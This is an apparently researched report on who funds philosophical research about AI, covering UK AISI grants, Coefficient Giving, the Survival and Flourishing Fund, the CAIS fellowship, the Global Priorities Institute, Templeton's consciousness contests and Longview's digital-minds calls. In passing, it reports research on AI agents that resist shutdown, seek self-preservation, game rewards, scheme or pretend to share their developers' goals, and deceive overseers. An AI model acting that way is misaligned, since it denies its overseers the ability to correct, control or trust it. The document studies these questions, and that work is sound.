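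The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of all applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

Philosophers could apply to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) welcomes non-technical applications that fit the project's priorities, states no preference between theoretical and empirical work, and accepts research papers as deliverables. But the institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the scope to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. A philosopher could propose a theory of when an AI agent should defer to a human who seems to be making a mistake. A proposal on whether shutting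 down an AI system could wrong it would probably fall outside the scope, even though the answer might affect which controls are permissible.

AISI's selection rules were also harder on philosophers than the ARC's. Applicants had to pass all five criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver), whereas an ARC applicant can make up for a weak score on benefit with a strong one on originality. For actionability, the UK AI Security Institute asks in *How to apply* for "clear, tangible outputs" that can contribute to policy or to safer systems. The default project length was one year, which is short for a philosopher and a computer scientist who have never worked together.

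The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave shortlisted applicants a research sponsor, an expert from the institute who helped them improve the proposal but had no vote on it. This could have helped philosophers make their research more practical, and it also gave the funder a chance to reshape the question before work started. The project's seven named AISI advisers come mostly from computer science and the study of the mind, and none works in a philosophy department.

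The projects AISI highlighted are technical, but some depend on normative assumptions. Economists at Yale and MIT will model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. At Stanford, one team will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, and another will study what data AI agents need to reflect "honest human preferences", according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A philosopher would ask why honest preferences are the right target. Someone may honestly want an agent to exaggerate a complaint to get a refund, but the shop would still have grounds to object.

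Ministers describe this research in much the same terms as BRAID. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents the grants as a way to encourage public confidence in AI as it "drives national renewal". A model of catastrophic misalignment seems as likely to reduce public confidence as to increase it, so this description probably had little influence on which projects won grants.

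When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the winners in February 2026, it planned to open a second round that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Its separate Challenge Fund has offered up to £200,000 per project, but for work on topics such as cyber-attacks and misuse, to which a moral philosopher would have even less to contribute.

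## What do funders worried about existential risk want from philosophers?

Safety funders have mostly paid philosophers to clarify ideas that technical researchers rely on, such as what it would take for an AI system to let people shut it down, and to work out how much the distant future should matter to donors. Philosophers seem to have received only a small part of these funders' money. They have the best chance of being funded if they can explain how their results would help prevent a catastrophe, which is easier for work on shutdown than on fair access to AI.

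### The main safety funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because it increasingly advises other major donors, and put its total giving since 2014 at more than US$4 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, gave a figure of more than US$8 billion. Both totals include global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Specialist staff run the grantmaking, and a philosopher's proposal may go to a programme officer who used to do technical research.

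The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, on which grants to make. In its unusual S-Process, several "recommenders" estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. If a laboratory would spend its first US$100,000 on an essential engineer and the next US$100,000 on conference travel, a recommender would value each dollar of the first sum much more highly. Tallinn estimates the value of following each recommender's advice in the same way. Software then combines all these numbers, and Tallinn can adjust the results.

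This procedure may suit unconventional philosophy better than a research council's. At the Australian Research Council, an application that divides the assessors is likely to rank below one that they all quite like. Under the S-Process, a few enthusiastic recommenders can be enough to get a project funded. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, got US$166,000 entirely on the advice of three of the twelve recommenders, those in the "Freedom Track".

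One of those nine was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher and AI2050 fellow, who served on the Fairness Track. Its recommenders look for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered, while those on the Freedom Track look for ways to prevent concentrations of authority. The fund expected each track to recommend US$2 million to US$4 million, but the Fairness Track recommended US$1.8 million and the Freedom Track US$13.99 million. The Fairness recommenders may have seen less worth funding, or Tallinn may have given less weight to their advice.

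The 2025 round totalled US$34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 86% went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The grantees closest to philosophy were probably the Rethink Priorities team, the Meaning Alignment Institute (US$149,000) and Forethought Research (US$103,000). Together they received about 1% of the money. This figure excludes smaller philosophical projects inside other organisations and gifts outside the round, such as the one to Seth Lazar's laboratory in 2024.

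For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute US$20 million to US$40 million. It added a round of US$2 million to US$4 million on human self-enhancement, which invites "philosophical research" on how people should use enhancement technologies. The organisers reason that people with enhanced intelligence could keep pace with AI instead of being displaced by it. A philosopher who works on the ethics of cognitive enhancement could therefore apply to a safety funder without changing topic.

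Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund are smaller. Longview advises wealthy donors and also makes grants, including through funding calls on digital minds, the safety funders' term for AI systems that might be conscious or sentient, or might matter morally for their own sake. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations from many people, and a small committee decides how to spend them. Its grants often go to individuals and are often in the tens of thousands of dollars, so it suits a philosopher who needs a few months' pay better than one who needs to fund a team.

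### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Most of these funders draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how limited money can help others most. Its supporters often compare problems on three measures. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in spending would solve. Neglectedness is how little people already spend on the problem. The less they spend, the larger the percentage increase from each extra dollar.

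The figures below are invented. They compare giving an extra US$100,000 to research on keeping advanced AI under control with giving it to research on what AI agents owe third parties, such as the shop in the refund example.

| | Control of advanced AI | Duties to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 1,000 | 100 |
| Current spending per year | US$100 million | US$1 million |
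| Increase from an extra US$100,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share solved by each 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share solved by the extra money | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Value of the extra money** | **0.1** | **1** |

Money spent on the philosophical problem does ten times as much good, even though the problem is a tenth as important, because hardly anyone else funds it.

The result also depends on the other two measures. Philosophers have disagreed about duties to strangers for a long time, so a funder might think that each 1% increase would solve only 0.005% of the second problem. The extra money would then be worth 0.05, half as much as in the first column. Importance can make a bigger difference. If losing control of AI could end humanity, and if the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born count fully, a funder might value solving the first problem at 100,000. The extra money would then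 be worth 10 if spent on the first problem, and more than it would be worth on the second at any plausible level of neglect.

Coefficient Giving uses these measures. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises placements in which trainees from a research training programme write assessments of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grants, partly by interviewing outside experts. The trainees also talk to potential grantees and "pitch them on important neglected work". A researcher may therefore first hear about a topic from the funder, which wouldn't happen in an investigator-led scheme.

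Applicants also need a theory of impact, an account of how their work would change the world. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a "plan for impact" for each project. For a philosopher, this means saying who will use the result, what they will do differently, and why that would make things go better. Someone studying the refund case could say that AI companies would use the findings to train their models. A safety funder would still ask what honest refund claims have to do with catastrophe. The applicant could answer that an agent that learns to deceive shops for its user may also learn to deceive the user or the people meant to oversee it. This makes the project easier to fund, but it shifts the focus from what the agent owes the shop to the harm it might do to others.

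### Philosophy in Coefficient Giving's calls

Coefficient Giving's call for technical safety research has a budget of roughly US$40 million, according to Granted AI, and the funder is open to spending much more. Most of the call covers experimental and mathematical work, such as interpreting what happens inside a model or estimating how often it will misbehave in rare cases. The last group of topics, "Alternative Approaches", includes new alignment agendas and "conceptual clarity" about the risks of artificial general intelligence. The funder favours research that studies large language models or has lessons for them. A philosopher could, for example, propose to work out what researchers mean when they say a language model is "scheming" against its developers, and what evidence would show it.

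The first stage of the application is only 300 words, and applicants hear back within two weeks. This is far less work than a research council application, though it is hard to make an unfamiliar philosophical idea convincing in 300 words. The amounts are large for philosophy. A tenth of the budget, if spent on conceptual work, would be US$4 million, more than Mona Simion's European Research Council grant.

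Other calls offer philosophers different openings:

| Call | Money | A project that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance (closed January 2026) | Usually US$200,000–2 million a year for one or two years | Which decisions a government must keep in human hands to prevent an AI-assisted coup |
| Capacity-building (rolling) | Grants average about US$300,000 | A summer school on AI risk for philosophy students |
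| Global health and wellbeing (closed August 2026) | US$10–30 million in total | Who should bear the risks when poorer countries adopt AI in health care |

The governance call covered policy, law, international coordination and "strategic analysis", according to a listing on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, excluded governance from two of its 2026 calls. But the projects in the governance call had to help reduce catastrophic risks, so a paper on whether police may use facial recognition would have had difficulty getting funded. According to Granted AI, Coefficient also wanted people to distil existing research into a more accessible form, which many academic philosophers would find less attractive than writing something new.

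The capacity-building call is open to individuals as well as organisations. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) lists training programmes, events, regular groups, and media such as magazines and podcasts. The purpose is to bring more people into work on "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. The call could therefore pay for a philosopher to teach or run a workshop, but probably not to spend a year on a book.

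Coefficient Giving has also started to look for people to run new organisations. *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders launched by September 2026, refers to critical problems "that no one owns". Coefficient is again drawn to neglected problems, but few philosophers have the experience to found an organisation or want to stop doing philosophy to run one.

### The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship

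In 2023 the safety funder Open Philanthropy supported a fellowship for philosophers run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building non-profit that Dan Hendrycks founded. The US$1,433,000 grant also covered a workshop on making models harder to fool and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so the fellowship cost less than the full amount.

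The Center for AI Safety's 2023 philosophy fellowship was open to PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, and applicants did not need to be experts on AI. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers, of whom nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Peter Railton and L.A. Paul, and four were AI researchers. Halfway through the program, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss each other's work, and asked for comments.

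According to CAIS, philosophers would help by finding confused concepts in the safety literature, clarifying them with the tools of analytic philosophy, and publishing the results so that researchers and decision-makers could adjust their plans. The last step is the weakest, since engineers do not usually read philosophy journals. The drafts and the AI researchers among the speakers may have helped the work reach engineers.

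The fellows had produced 18 papers by the time CAIS reported on the programme, and some questioned assumptions that safety funders often rely on. J. Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. If the claim is true, giving an AI a harmless-looking goal offers little protection. Gallow used decision theory to ask how a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to act. Gallow found that the agent would tend to protect its existing desires and keep its options open, but found no general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that instrumental convergence gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

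Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. The boat-racing agent in the first section learned to collect points because its designers had to express their aim as a reward. Designers can instead tell a language agent to finish the race, and can read its plans. This is a fair point about specifying goals, but it is less reassuring about oversight, because a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour.

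The same two philosophers also argued that some language agents could have wellbeing. On one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If that's right, and a language agent has desires, its life could go well or badly too, perhaps even if it isn't conscious. The Center for AI Safety's page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists AI wellbeing as a focus of the fellowship, so a safety funder was paying for research on harm to AI systems as well as harm from them.

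Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown has the clearest theory of impact. Thornley proved that agents meeting some reasonable-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. Thornley then proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to change when they are shut down. Thornley and four co-authors later trained simple agents this way. This work turned a problem in decision theory into something engineers could test, although success with simple agents does not show that the method would work on a frontier model.

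The grant works out at no more than US$80,000 per paper. The whole grant was about twice the cost of the first section's illustrative joint project, but it supported many more philosophers because they needed no laboratory. CAIS also used the fellowship for field-building. Fellows received US$50,000 for a workshop with technical researchers, wrote newspaper articles, and created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited. The journal has also had a special issue connected to ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project. It is somewhat awkward that Hendrycks, who heads CAIS, helped choose what a leading philosophy journal would publish on AI safety, even if referees also read the papers.

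CAIS does not seem to have run the fellowship again.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, which opened in 2018, was a longer commitment. It employed philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, with building a community of academics around these questions.

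Open Philanthropy gave the institute £2,065,000 in February 2023 and later made two more grants totalling £2,395,000. The three grants, worth about US$5.6 million together, paid for operating costs, so researchers did not have to promise particular papers in return. The institute had received earlier support from Open Philanthropy and also had other donors.

AI was a minority interest. The publication list of the Global Priorities Institute includes 101 philosophy papers, some of them by outside contributors to its working paper series:

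| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Future generations and extinction | 40 |
| Decision theory and moral uncertainty | 27 |
| Risks from AI | 13 |
| Digital minds | 9 |
| Political philosophy | 6 |
| Mind and value | 6 |

Much of the rest dealt with the foundations of the funders' reasoning. One example is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a large benefit that is certain. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for sure or take a one-in-a-billion chance of making possible a future with a million billion lives. The second option has an expected value of a million lives, 1,000 times that of the first. Any one grant probably has a tiny chance of preventing human extinction, so a donor who rejects fanaticism has less reason to make it. Hayden Wilkinson, a researcher at the institute, defended fanaticism, while other papers on the list argued for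 moderation.

David Thorstad, also at the institute, produced some of the most direct criticism. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argued that people who think extinction is likely should often place less value on preventing it. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing only this century's risk would increase this to five. If the risk is 1% per century, the same intervention would raise the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because the risk in later centuries is unchanged. To assign the intervention astronomical value, a donor has to believe that the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Many people who worry about AI do believe this, since they expect a well-behaved superintelligence to protect humanity from other threats.

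The institute closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing statement, saying only that interested researchers would continue much of the work. Funding had become less plentiful than in its early years, but Open Philanthropy's later grants together exceeded its February 2023 grant, so it is unclear whether a lack of money caused the closure. The institute's papers, graduates and research agendas remain, but philosophers have lost one of the few places that offered several years of secure employment to work on these questions.

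### Does one moral outlook narrow the field?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a well-known version of this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that research on existential risk relied too heavily on a single approach, one that combined hopes for radical technological progress with a form of utilitarianism and a very strong concern for the distant future. Few people hold this combination of views, but the research is about risks to everyone. Cremer and Kemp also said colleagues worried that publishing the paper would cost them funding. These worries are evidence that researchers were afraid, but they don't show that any funder would have punished them.

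A funder's outlook can affect grants even when everyone is fair-minded, as the invented figures above show. A funder who counts all possible future people will rank control of AI far above duties to third parties, while one who thinks that people alive today have the strongest claims may reverse that order. The first funder could therefore reject a philosopher's proposal on duties to third parties because of an assumption about population ethics that the proposal never mentions.

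The small number of donors makes this worse. A research council has many assessors with different moral views, but two safety funders' AI grants have depended largely on what one couple and Jaan Tallinn want. Relying on a few donors is also financially risky. Sam Bankman-Fried, once among effective altruism's largest backers, is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. The head of one charity told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder.

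Safety funders have several good replies to the charge that they care only about the distant future. One is that an impartial outlook leaves room for a wide range of causes. Coefficient's call on AI, health and wellbeing emphasises people in poorer countries, and Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) stresses that the call covers policy and research rather than new AI tools. Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) reports that Coefficient has committed US$4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to the recommendations of GiveWell, which analyses what works in global health. But very little of that money is for philosophy, so it does not help philosophers of AI much.

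They can also point to the critics they have paid. Gallow and Thorstad both attacked arguments for prioritising the risk of AI catastrophe while in posts that Open Philanthropy supported. Thorstad's work alone would be hard to explain if the funder had demanded agreement. But both wrote about questions that effective altruists already treated as central. Only six of the institute's 101 philosophy papers were in political philosophy, and at least three of those concerned the long-term future.

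In 2023 Open Philanthropy went further and offered prizes for essays that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) reports 135 entries and six prizes worth US$225,000 in total. Most of the winners argued for less alarm. Basil Halperin and two co-authors, for example, argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that investors expecting either explosive growth or extinction would have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates would be higher than they were. Another winner estimated a chance of under 1% that AI systems would, by default, pretend to share their developers' goals.

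A separate US$75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which skilled forecasters thought AI much less likely to cause extinction than AI experts did. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's AI worldview. (Open Philanthropy had already granted the institute US$6.3 million for future research.)

The prizes are good evidence that the funder tolerates disagreement about facts. But the contest was about timelines and probabilities, while Cremer and Kemp's criticism is mainly about values. An essay arguing that donors should prioritize justice among people alive today, whatever the risk of extinction, would not have answered either of the contest's questions. Open Philanthropy could fairly reply that all donors must act on some values. Philosophers therefore have reason to want more donors with different values, but little reason to expect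 Open Philanthropy to fund every outlook equally.

### New money from Anthropic

There may soon be many more donors, though they won't necessarily have different values. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public on November 19, 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth US$112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and matches employees' gifts of shares. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the public listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities.

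Very little of this has reached researchers yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the plans made public so far do not seem to mention philosophy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly US$40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection assumes that OpenAI also goes public. Even a thousandth of that sum would be US$40 million a year, about the size of Coefficient's whole technical call.

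The obvious worry is that this funding may not be independent of AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. If funding for safety research depends on AI companies' share prices, a philosopher who argues that nobody should build superintelligence is recommending something that could reduce funding for such arguments. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter suggested that this might be fine, because funding would matter much less if AI had stalled. That argument is more convincing for research on preventing catastrophe than for research on how existing AI agents should treat people, which would matter just as much after a crash.

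Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the IPO has made many effective altruists very rich. If the new donors share the existing funders' outlook, they may pay for more of the same research. But by the funders' own reasoning, each extra dollar spent this way would gradually achieve less. In the earlier example, an extra US$100,000 for control of AI was worth 10 if solving the problem was worth 100,000. If annual spending on control rose tenfold, to US$1 billion, the same gift would be worth only 1, the same as if it went to work on duties to third parties. A safety funder could therefore come to support a wider range of philosophy without changing its moral outlook, provided it believed that philosophers could make progress.

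## How do Templeton and safety funders differ on whether machines have minds?

The Templeton foundations fund research on what minds and agency are, and AI is only one of the cases studied. Longview Philanthropy, the main safety funder in this area, supports work that could help companies and governments deal with AI systems that might have minds, even if nobody can yet tell whether they do. A philosopher of mind will therefore usually have a better chance of funding from Templeton, while a moral or political philosopher may do better with Longview.

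### The Rochester institute

The John Templeton Foundation is giving US$4.2 million over three years to the Virtual Institute for the Physics of Agentic Intelligence, according to the University of Rochester's *Can AI want something?* (2026). Gourab Ghoshal, a physicist and computer scientist at Rochester, leads the institute. Physicists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists from five other institutions, including Dartmouth College and the Santa Fe Institute, will take part.

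Under the institute's demanding definition, an agent generates its own goals and pursues them on its own behalf. A language-model agent that spends all day claiming refunds for its user might not qualify.

The work has three strands. The first examines the philosophical foundations of agency and meaning. The second will produce mathematical models of how autonomous systems arise and sustain themselves. The third concerns "semantic information", the information that living things gather and organise to survive. A bacterium that can't tell where the sugar is will starve, so this information matters to the bacterium itself. An AI agent seeking a refund may have a lot of information about the shop, but somebody else pays for its electricity, so it will keep running whether or not it gets the money.

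The team starts from the idea that living things may have a kind of agency that today's AI lacks. Ghoshal says that "capability isn't the same thing as agency", and Adam Frank, an astrophysicist on the team, says that life is the only physical system to show real intelligence. In its announcement, the university goes further and says that machines do whatever people have programmed them to do. This is too simple, since nobody programmed the boat-racing agent in the first section to go round in circles. But the research plan doesn't depend on that claim. The team will investigate the conditions under which artificial systems might show features of autonomous agency, so it could conclude that some do.

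### Templeton's contests between theories of consciousness

Templeton World Charity Foundation has committed US$30 million to research on consciousness. There are at least a dozen notable theories of how the brain produces it, and the foundation hopes to reduce the number. Its main method is the "structured adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment whose results should count against at least one of the theories.

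Each contest begins with a workshop. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* lists six workshops held between 2018 and 2021. Five led to funded projects, including one hosted by the philosophers David Chalmers and Ned Block at New York University. At the sixth, held at the University of Arizona, a group that included the physicist Roger Penrose could not find a suitable experiment.

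The first contest was between two prominent theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain.

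Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image appeared for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. For 34 of them, the recordings came from electrodes inside the brain. The theories' supporters helped write the predictions and pass criteria, but other researchers collected and analysed the data.

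| What the researchers tested | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The front holds it | The back holds it, and the front adds nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays in view | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Almost no sign of the second burst; lasting activity in a small share of sites at the back |
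| Which areas synchronise | The front, briefly, with areas that specialise in faces or objects | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Brief links with the front on one of two measures; no lasting synchrony at the back |

The results challenged both theories. The foundation's grant description defined success as "decisive, field-transformative evidence" for one theory and against the other, and by that standard the contest failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the researchers declined to declare a winner.

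The programme looks more successful by other standards. Dawid Potgieter, who coordinated it for the foundation, told Quanta Magazine in *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (2019) that he did not expect to arrive at a single theory that explained everything about consciousness. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project, thought such contests could be worthwhile even if the rivals never changed their minds, because everyone else might. The contest also forced both sides to say exactly what their theories implied, which they had previously been able to avoid.

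This kind of research is slow and expensive. The first workshop took place in March 2018, and the main results came out seven years later. The foundation awarded US$3,499,941 to test the same theories against each other again, this time in animals. That grant was due to end in November 2024, but Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published the protocol only this February.

The results are also hard to apply to AI. Liad Mudrik, one of the first contest's leaders, said in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025) that the work might help people understand which systems are conscious. But the experiment tested claims about parts of the brain, and a language model doesn't have a prefrontal cortex. The part of each theory that matters for AI is its more abstract core. If global broadcasting is enough for consciousness, engineers could presumably build a computer that does it.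 If consciousness depends on integrated information, the computer's physical connections matter, and better software alone might make no difference. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, these cores are difficult to test directly, and a theorist could respond to a bad result by revising the claim about the brain and keeping the core.

### Longview's calls on digital minds

Longview issued its first funding call in May 2025, jointly with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* describes it as the first large-scale funding call specifically on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status (mattering morally for one's own sake). Longview issued a second call in 2026, with a deadline of July 24.

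Zach Freitas-Groff, the Longview programme officer who announced both calls, is an economist by training. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025), Freitas-Groff wrote that until recently there had seemed to be little to do in this area except "perhaps more philosophy of mind and perhaps some ethics", with no assurance that either would make much progress. That changed when more practical projects emerged, such as testing whether language models can report accurately on their own internal states. Freitas-Groff also thought the subject was badly neglected, with only a few dozen people working on it full-time, and that society might soon make decisions about AI systems that would be hard to reverse.

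*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites surveys from 2021 to 2023 in which 20% of Americans believed that existing AI systems were sentient and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

The 2026 call from Longview had three tracks:

| Track | Money | Could a philosopher apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for applied work | Typically US$50,000–2 million | Yes |
| Research fellowships | US$55,000–150,000 a year for one or two years, plus support for research costs | Only with a doctorate or equivalent experience in a listed field |
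| Career development fellowships | A stipend that depends on the fellow's experience, location and length of stay | Yes |

The research fellowships listed computer science, neuroscience, related technical disciplines, law, medicine and applied social science as fields. Philosophy was missing, as it had been in the 2025 version, Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, which paid up to US$125,000 a year. The omission is strange for a programme about consciousness and moral status. It probably reflects a shortage of technical researchers more than a low opinion of philosophers, since Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* lists philosophers among the people it hopes to bring into the field.

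The other tracks are useful to philosophers. A career development fellowship can pay for a PhD, a postdoctoral position or time off teaching, and the applied grants are large enough to employ a team. Philosophers can also enter the field through programmes that Longview cites as models, such as AI Sentience Scholars, which offers six months of part-time research. Harvard University's *Neuromatch* lists philosophy and ethics among the backgrounds the programme accepts.

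In its 2026 call, Longview said it was most interested in philosophy that addresses the field's strategy, moral and political questions about how society should respond to AI, or the nature of valence, which is what makes an experience good or bad for whoever has it. It was less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind with no connection to these topics. A philosopher who wanted to argue that consciousness can't be physical would therefore have been a worse fit than one who wanted to ask whether a company may delete a system that has a 10% chance of being conscious.

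Longview also wanted applicants in every track to understand how digital minds relate to catastrophic or existential risk. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth has warned that people who wrongly believe an AI system is conscious may object to the controls that keep it safe, and may waste resources on the welfare of systems that have none. If some AI systems do have interests, people might reduce conflict with them by offering them something they want. Longview lists trade with AI systems among its research topics, and Freitas-Groff, in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), asked for more work on how such trade would affect the systems' own interests.

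This criterion doesn't require an applicant to agree with Longview about AI risk, since a philosopher could understand the argument about safety controls and still think it exaggerated. But Longview also looks for commitment to "high-impact work of plausible practical relevance", and someone who cared about AI suffering only for its own sake would have less to say about impact than someone who could connect that suffering to catastrophe.

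### Who won the money?

Longview has apparently not published a list of winners for either round, though it offers to share information about its grantees on request. This makes its grants much harder to judge than Templeton's consciousness grants, which have public pages naming their directors. Outsiders can't easily check, for example, how many philosophers won applied grants or whether the note on philosophy reflected what Longview had funded the year before.

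After the 2025 round, Longview had no money for about US$2.5 million worth of projects that it had vetted and wanted to support. That is less than the cost of Templeton's animal contest. Longview directed over US$50 million to all causes in 2025, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

More money may be coming. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, now seemed open to supporting work on digital minds. The Navigation Fund has passed its part of the programme to the Astera Institute, which plans to spend more than US$600 million over a decade studying how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. That project is much closer to Templeton's kind of science than to Longview's, and about 20 times the size of Templeton's consciousness programme.

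### Settling the question or preparing for it

The main differences are these:

| | Rochester institute | Templeton's contests | Longview's 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn what distinguishes living agents from machines | Reduce the number of theories of consciousness | Prepare society for AI that has a mind or seems to |
| Time horizon | Three years | Seven years from first workshop to main result | Effects in the near or medium term |
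| People | Mostly scientists, with some philosophers | Rival theorists and neutral laboratories | Technical researchers, lawyers and social scientists first, with some routes for philosophers |
| Methods | Conceptual work and mathematical models | Preregistered experiments on brains | Tests on AI systems, surveys, legal and political research |
| Success | General principles of agency | Evidence that counts decisively against a theory | More people in the field and better decisions about AI |

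Neither side requires its researchers to reach a particular answer. The Rochester team might find that a machine could be an agent. Longview prefers open-minded work to advocacy, and worries about attributing minds to AI both too readily and too rarely.

Templeton and safety funders disagree more about whether anyone can answer the question soon enough to be useful. Longview asks how governments should act if the science of AI consciousness doesn't improve much. The first Templeton contest somewhat supports this pessimism, because seven years of careful work ruled out neither theory. A company deciding this winter whether to let a model end abusive conversations can't wait for the next result.

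But Longview's alternatives also need some theory. It favours experiments that could "sidestep otherwise intractable philosophical questions", for example by studying what models report about themselves. Suppose a model says that it dreads being shut down. It learned to write from text by people, many of whom dread death, so it might say this whether or not it felt anything. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers can investigate what causes a model to describe itself as conscious without first deciding what consciousness is. But to treat the description as evidence of feeling, they need a view about how feelings and reports are connected, which is the kind of question philosophers of mind argue about.

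### One proposal, rewritten for each funder

Suppose a philosopher and a computer scientist want to study whether a language-model agent can want something. They noticed that when a shop refuses a refund, the agent tries another way to get it. This looks like wanting the refund, though a thermostat also keeps working until the room reaches the right temperature, and few people think it wants the room to be warm. The first draft of their proposal discusses theories of desire and describes an experiment in which agents choose between finishing a task and getting other things, such as more running time.

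For the John Templeton Foundation, researchers would begin with living things. They could build two simulated agents that try to win refunds from a shop, one with free computing and one that has to pay for its computing out of its refunds. They would then scramble the information each agent has about the shop's rules. The first agent would win fewer refunds but keep running, while the second would eventually run out of money and stop. The shop's rules therefore matter to the second agent's survival, much as the location of sugar matters to a bacterium's.

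The philosophical part of the project would ask whether having something at stake in this way is enough to count as wanting. A sceptic could object that programmers gave the second agent its stake. The researchers could reply that evolution gave the bacterium its stake, so the origin of a goal may not matter. To fit the foundation's Intelligence Venture, they might also compare Aristotle's view that living things have ends of their own with Buddhist accounts of craving. They would succeed if they found a principle that applied to bacteria, people and machines, even if no AI company changed anything as a result.

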